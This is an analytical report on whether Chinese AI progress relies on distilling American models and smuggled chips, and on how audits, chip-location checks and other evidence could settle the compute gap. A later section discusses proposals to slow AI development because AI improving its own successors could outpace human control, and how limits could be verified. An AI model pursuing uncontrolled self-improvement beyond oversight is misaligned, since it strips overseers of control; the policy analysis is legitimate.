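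Most of the published Chinese inventions that Chan mentioned make models cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with the larger steps: modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models. Chinese companies followed, and they could do much of that by reading papers, hiring good engineers and knowing that an approach had already worked elsewhere. This requires no fake accounts and would also leave Chinese models a few months behind, so the lag is not evidence that their progress comes from distillation in particular.

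Some specialists expect that cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models would do limited damage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models gives a student model a very good starting point for learning to reason, but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers no longer need Claude or GPT. If those open models learned from Claude, some of the American contribution would remain, but it would be almost impossible to measure.

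These, like the official's, are informed opinions rather than measurements. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't excuse thousands of fraudulent accounts. The claim that it is the main reason for China's progress is untested, but it very likely helped, since companies would hardly have gone to so much trouble for data that didn't improve their models.

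### A weaker rival and a greater threat

If Chinese progress is mostly copied, China's own ability is lower than its models' test scores suggest. A laboratory that depends on copying another's models will struggle to overtake it, and may fall back if it loses access. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios took this view in a memo of 23 April 2026, writing that copying doesn't reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

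The claim that China copies American models also makes China look more dangerous. If copying works, a capability that cost an American company billions of dollars can appear in a Chinese model months later, and export controls on chips will hold China back less than their supporters hope. Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. In its letter about Alibaba, the company said that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, the model it had held back from general release. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have already trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

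*Beijing's AI Playbook* both discounts China's progress and warns about it. The two committees called the progress "apparent", but their chairmen warned in the foreword that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cyber security. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Both statements can be true, since an attack on a hospital does no less harm if the attacker's software was copied. Anyone preparing defences needs to know what the model can do, while who invented its abilities matters more for forecasting whether China could take the lead.

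People also disagree about what distillation means for export controls. Reuters suggested that it could undercut the chip rules by letting Chinese developers build on American work. Anthropic argued that it strengthens the case for the controls, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips and because Chinese successes that rely on copying don't show that the controls have failed. The first point is reasonable. The second depends on how much of the success was copied, which nobody has measured. Without that measurement, supporters of the controls can attribute any strong Chinese model to copying, while opponents can attribute it to Chinese ingenuity.

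## What evidence could settle the open claims

Nobody has published a measurement of how much Chinese developers gained from distillation, and other disputed quantities also lack published measurements. People in China know some of these quantities, such as Huawei's chip output, but keep them secret, and nobody has measured the rest. The table covers the four quantities that matter most for American policy.

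| Open quantity | What would raise the estimate | What would lower it | Who could find out | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Auditors can't find chips that Nvidia sold | Auditors find nearly all of them | Nvidia, server makers, the Commerce Department | Mostly not yet collected, some in secret case files |
| Huawei's output | Teardowns find plenty of fast Chinese-made memory | New chips still use slow or foreign memory | Teardown firms, satellite analysts, intelligence agencies | Partly public, but Huawei's own count is secret |
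| Unreleased Chinese models | A laboratory releases a model far above the trend | Release after release stays on the trend | Testing institutes, intelligence agencies | Public after release, otherwise secret |
| State intentions | Beijing orders companies to pool chips for AGI | Large new clusters go to ordinary commercial work | Readers of Chinese documents, intelligence agencies | Plans are public, leaders' discussions are secret |

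### Chip-location checks

The most direct evidence on smuggling would be a record of where each exported chip is. In a "ping-based" check, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in China. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer.

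A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, broken or disconnected. A correct reply doesn't show who is using the chip, and a chip in Malaysia could reply correctly while training a model for a Chinese company. The owners of chips already smuggled into China have no reason to install software that reports their location, so the method would reveal much more about future smuggling than about past smuggling.

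The Chip Security Act would require checks on where advanced chips are, but it allows several kinds. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic on-site audits, pings, regular certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips, and other mechanisms that the commerce secretary may choose. These would produce evidence of very different quality, and the reliability of a certification, for example, would depend on the company's own record-keeping.

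The chip industry has disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. A trial on a few thousand chips would be better evidence of whether tracking works than either statement.

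Supporters also argue that tracking chips would allow more trade. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says that without tracking, the Commerce Department must choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and exports that smugglers can divert. This argument is plausible for sales to Malaysia but less so for licensed sales to China, whose government has already raised security concerns about the H20 and is unlikely to be reassured by a chip that reports its location to an American server.

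Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 7 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after the Supermicro indictment. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), records a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks' office, named it as one of three chip bills that senators expected to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

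On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counted three measures and described Scott's approval as the last they needed. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the Senate by Tom Cotton, is probably another, because Senator Jim Banks said Cotton's legislation was "baked into that bill" (Prokerala, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

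### What an audit would show

Megaspeed's chips could serve as a worked example of an audit. The Singaporean company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, or 63%. Megaspeed has since announced an inventory of all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Suppose independent auditors carried out the inventory and found 90% of the imported chips.

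Auditors would have located 122,400 chips, so at most 13,600 from the batch could be in China. If the missing chips were of the same types as before, they would equal about 30,000 H100s instead of 111,000. In the rough version of Epoch AI's calculation, with the detection rate held at 24.5%, the total for all smuggling would then fall from about 620,000 H100e to 490,000. The audit still wouldn't show that Megaspeed had smuggled 13,600 chips, since some could be broken, in storage or lawfully resold.

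The auditors would also have to match serial numbers and visit every site at about the same time, or the owner could move servers from one site to the next ahead of them. They would need to randomly choose which chips to check, because they could not infer anything about the rest of the batch from a sample Megaspeed chose. If they found 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen chips, they could be fairly confident that between 88% and 92% of the whole batch was there.

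Even a perfect audit shows only where chips were on the day of the inspection. The buyers in the Blackwell allegation against DeepSeek supposedly passed an inspection and then shipped the servers to China. Epoch AI also lists a $120 million order, placed through a broker called William, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff. They went to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

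The audit would reveal very little about chips outside the batch. The 13,600 missing chips would be less than 3% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025, so other buyers would have to account for nearly all the rest. Finding 90% of Megaspeed's chips in place wouldn't mean that 90% of other companies' chips are in place, because investigators picked Megaspeed for being suspicious and the company has known for more than a year that they were interested. Auditors who looked only at high-risk countries would also miss buyers elsewhere. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two buyers in California have Chinese owners, though that alone doesn't mean any chips left the state.

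Auditors could learn about the whole market by sampling buyers at random from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, giving more weight to large orders. The Commerce Department could demand those records. Auditors would learn more about the total from fifty buyers chosen this way than from a complete inventory of the most notorious one.

### Trade figures, prices and court cases

Anyone can make a simpler check using trade statistics. If Taiwan records more server exports to Malaysia than Malaysia records as imports from Taiwan, some servers may have gone elsewhere. But such gaps are also common in legal trade. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, some goods leave in one year and arrive in the next, and customs codes group AI servers with other computers. Smugglers can also declare the first shipment correctly in both countries and mislabel only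 the second, to China.

Comparing a buyer's chip purchases with its electricity supply is more promising. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case would need well over 100 megawatts, and a buyer without a site of that size can't be running them. Prosecutors made a similar argument in the indictment, where they alleged that the company that bought the servers couldn't store or use so many. A supplier could make the same comparison before shipping an order.

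*Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in November 2026 to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt also created a natural experiment on how chips are smuggled into China. If those countries were the main route, prices on China's grey market should rise sharply once dealers have sold their stock. If prices hardly move, smugglers are using other routes, or smuggling was already a small part of supply. Reporters could track prices by calling the same dealers every month.

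Court cases provide firmer numbers, but slowly. The Tom's Hardware headline also mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At the usual eight chips each, that would be about 7,300 chips, more than in all but three of the 12 cases on Epoch AI's list. An analyst would first have to check that the servers aren't already part of one of those cases.

The detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes known, would help most, and the Commerce Department could estimate it from its own files. It could use the method ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some, catch a second group, and see how many are already marked. Suppose journalists had found 12 smuggling schemes and investigators had separately found 20, six of them the same. The journalists would have found 30% of the investigators' schemes, so their 12 would suggest a total of about 40. The method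 assumes that journalists and investigators work independently. But reporters often get tips from officials, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, and both groups may miss the same careful smugglers.

More tips would raise the detection rate. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). If it becomes law, the number of known cases will probably rise sharply even if smuggling doesn't increase, and some people will probably mistake that rise for a surge in smuggling.

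### Huawei's output

A teardown shows who made a chip's dies and memory, and roughly when. Teardowns of the Ascend 950 would test Epoch AI's estimate that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use fast memory made in China. If engineers found Chinese memory in most of the 950s they opened, the estimate would be too low. But a few purchased samples might all come from one production run, so teardown firms would need chips from several customers and several months.

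Analysts could estimate how many chips Huawei has made from the serial numbers on a small sample. If a factory numbers its products in sequence and the sample is random, adding the average gap between the sampled numbers to the highest one gives a good estimate of the total. For example, if an analyst has five chips and the highest number is 500,000, the estimate is about 600,000. Allied statisticians used this method on German tanks in the Second World War. They estimated that Germany produced 327 tanks in August 1942, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. German records later showed 342. Huawei could defeat the method by numbering its chips at random.

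Stock-market filings are useful because a company that lies in them can face penalties. SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei, is listed and reports how many wafers it ships, but not how many carry Ascend dies. Huawei is not listed. Among the model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax have had to publish accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If a company reports spending $200 million a year on rented computing and pays $2 per GPU-hour, it is using about 100 million GPU-hours, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running all year. The accounts don't have to say which chips those were or what country they were in.

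Satellite images work best for large sites. Analysts used them to estimate the computing power at Horinger from its cooling equipment. By the same reasoning, a single site with a million H100e would need about 1.4 gigawatts, along with substations and cooling plant that would be hard to hide. The same chips spread over 200 ordinary data centres would be nearly invisible. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and perhaps intercepted messages, but secret sources don't guarantee a good estimate. For example, Kessler presumably had access to such sources when he told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips.

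### Unreleased models and state intentions

Standardised tests have largely settled how good published Chinese models are, to within a few months. They can't measure models that a laboratory keeps private, but each release shows, after a delay, what the laboratory had. If Chinese companies were hiding much stronger systems, some of their releases should eventually jump well above the trend. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were strong, but neither made such a jump on Epoch AI's scale or the newer version of the Intelligence Index. Testing institutes could improve this evidence by running the same private questions on every important Chinese model in the week it is released.

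Estimates of computing power also limit how much training a secret model could have had. If all the chips at Horinger worked on one model for 90 days, as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s worked on V3, they could perform about 65 times as many operations as V3's training took. The assumption of equal efficiency is generous, because Huawei's chips have been worse at training. A rumoured model that needed 1,000 times V3's computing would therefore require a site that nobody has found, or a great many rented chips.

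The best public evidence of a state race to AGI would be an order to act on that goal, such as a budget line for one national laboratory, instructions to ByteDance or Alibaba to hand over chips, or the sudden transfer of leading researchers to a closed institute. Hannas and colleagues also suggest watching whether Wuhan's social simulator spreads to other cities. National technology programmes in China usually begin as local demonstrations, and Wuhan has already hosted the first stage of at least two. The case that the state wants this form of AGI would be stronger if Beijing paid to copy the simulator in many cities, and weaker if the project stayed in Wuhan for years.

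Evidence that the state is not racing to build AGI is harder to collect, since no document can prove that a secret programme doesn't exist. The most informative sign would be what the government does when chips become plentiful. If it lets companies use big new clusters for shopping, video and office software, it is probably not racing.

### Proposals for better tracking

In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues concluded from DeepSeek that the United States and its allies had no dependable way to track Chinese progress in AI. They called for serious resources to track Chinese technology generally, and argued that the Chinese government understands foreign science far better than the US government understands Chinese science. Hannas knows the subject as the CIA's former senior expert on open-source analysis of China, but he is also asking for more of the work he does.

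DeepSeek is a good example of the problem because so little about it was secret. The company published V3's design, training time and cost in December 2024, yet policymakers in Washington were astonished a month later. More people who read Chinese technical papers and can run the models would have helped, whereas more spies would have added little. CAISI has since filled part of this gap by testing leading Chinese models, but its tests cover capabilities, not chips, budgets or intentions.

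On chips, CNAS (2025) said the government mostly punishes smuggling after the fact, and described the Commerce Department's export bureau as "chronically understaffed and underfunded". It recommended using intelligence to find shell companies and smuggling routes before the chips leave. This would improve enforcement, and it would also improve estimates of smuggling if someone published the totals. Without published totals, the public would still have to choose between Epoch AI's estimated range and an official's word.

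The easiest way to reduce the uncertainty substantially would be for the big American cloud companies to disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. Estimates of this vary far more than estimates of smuggling, and each company could look up its own figure. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may force some disclosure, because data centres that serve Chinese companies will have to apply to the Commerce Department for licences. The department could then publish a total without naming customers.

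### What the uncertainty means for limits on AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outpace people's ability to control it. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

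Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese researcher noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and another noted that Amodei wanted both cooperation with China and a wider American lead over it.

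Rhodium Group links the two requests by reasoning that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December that the American industry shouldn't pause unless China joined, and that the chances of this were "very low", "but we should try".

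The US lead in models is too short to allow the slowdown of a year or two that he wants. Kimi K3 lagged by four or five months, and the largest lag for a leading Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was 14 months. Better tests won't change that, so whether the United States needs China to slow down depends mainly on computing power, where the estimates are much less certain.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, concludes that the US has room to slow its research because it has about nine times China's AI compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. On these estimates, the American laboratory could give up much of that extra speed for safety work and still keep pace. Anthropic has called compute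 the most important ingredient of frontier models and described the democracies' lead as substantial, which supports Parrack's case more than Anthropic's own.

The nine-to-one figure is high compared with others. The next table varies only the amount of smuggling, across Epoch AI's range. It assumes about 14 million H100e for the United States and uses ChinaTalk's central figures for China's lawful, domestic and rented chips.

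| Smuggled chips, H100e | US lead over chips in China | US lead if rented chips count as Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 8.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 660,000 | 6.9 times | 4.6 times |
| 1.6 million | 4.7 times | 3.5 times |

Smuggling alone can cut the lead by almost half, and rented chips could matter even more. If Chinese companies rented 9 million H100e, the top of the possible range, the last column of the middle row would fall to about 1.3 times. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory with half the advantage he assumes would be about 1.3 times as fast as its rival and could slow down only a little.

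Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies can't. By ChinaTalk's count, the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s was physically in China, nearly three times what xAI had at the end of 2025. If China pooled them, national totals would be the wrong comparison, and uncertainty about state intentions would matter as much as uncertainty about chips. He also warns that an American lead is worth little if China can steal or copy the models, and chip counts can't show whether it can.

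Amodei's argument is therefore right if China has many hidden or rented chips and would pool them, and wrong, or at least too strong, if it has few and they stay scattered. The available evidence doesn't yet show which is the case. Anyone who uses the top estimates of Chinese compute to argue against slowing down should also accept their implication that a great many chips got past export controls.

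A formal limit would raise a further problem, because each government would have to check that the other was complying. The two already have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump spoke of joint guardrails but gave no details. Unlike the hotline, a cap on computing power would require inspections. Smuggled chips are on no official register, and Epoch AI's estimated range for them is equivalent to about four to twenty sites the size of Horinger. Satellites could help enforce a ban on new gigawatt-scale data centres, but not a ceiling on each country's total compute.

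A limit on recursive self-improvement would concern what researchers and models do inside a building, so to enforce it, both countries would need something like the evaluators Amodei wants in American companies. Chinese officials would also have to believe that foreign inspectors weren't there to steal secrets or widen the American lead. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that need the rival's help, and argues that a slowdown by one side alone won't work.

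Chip counts would not change some people's conclusions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, and no estimate puts the United States many years ahead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. He would have it resume only if the Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

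That plan depends on judging Beijing's intentions, but it would also produce evidence about them. If Beijing rejected a specific offer that bound both countries equally and let each inspect the other, a Chinese race to AGI would look more likely, though Beijing could also have refused because it distrusts Washington. If it accepted and let inspectors in, that would be very hard to reconcile with a secret crash programme.
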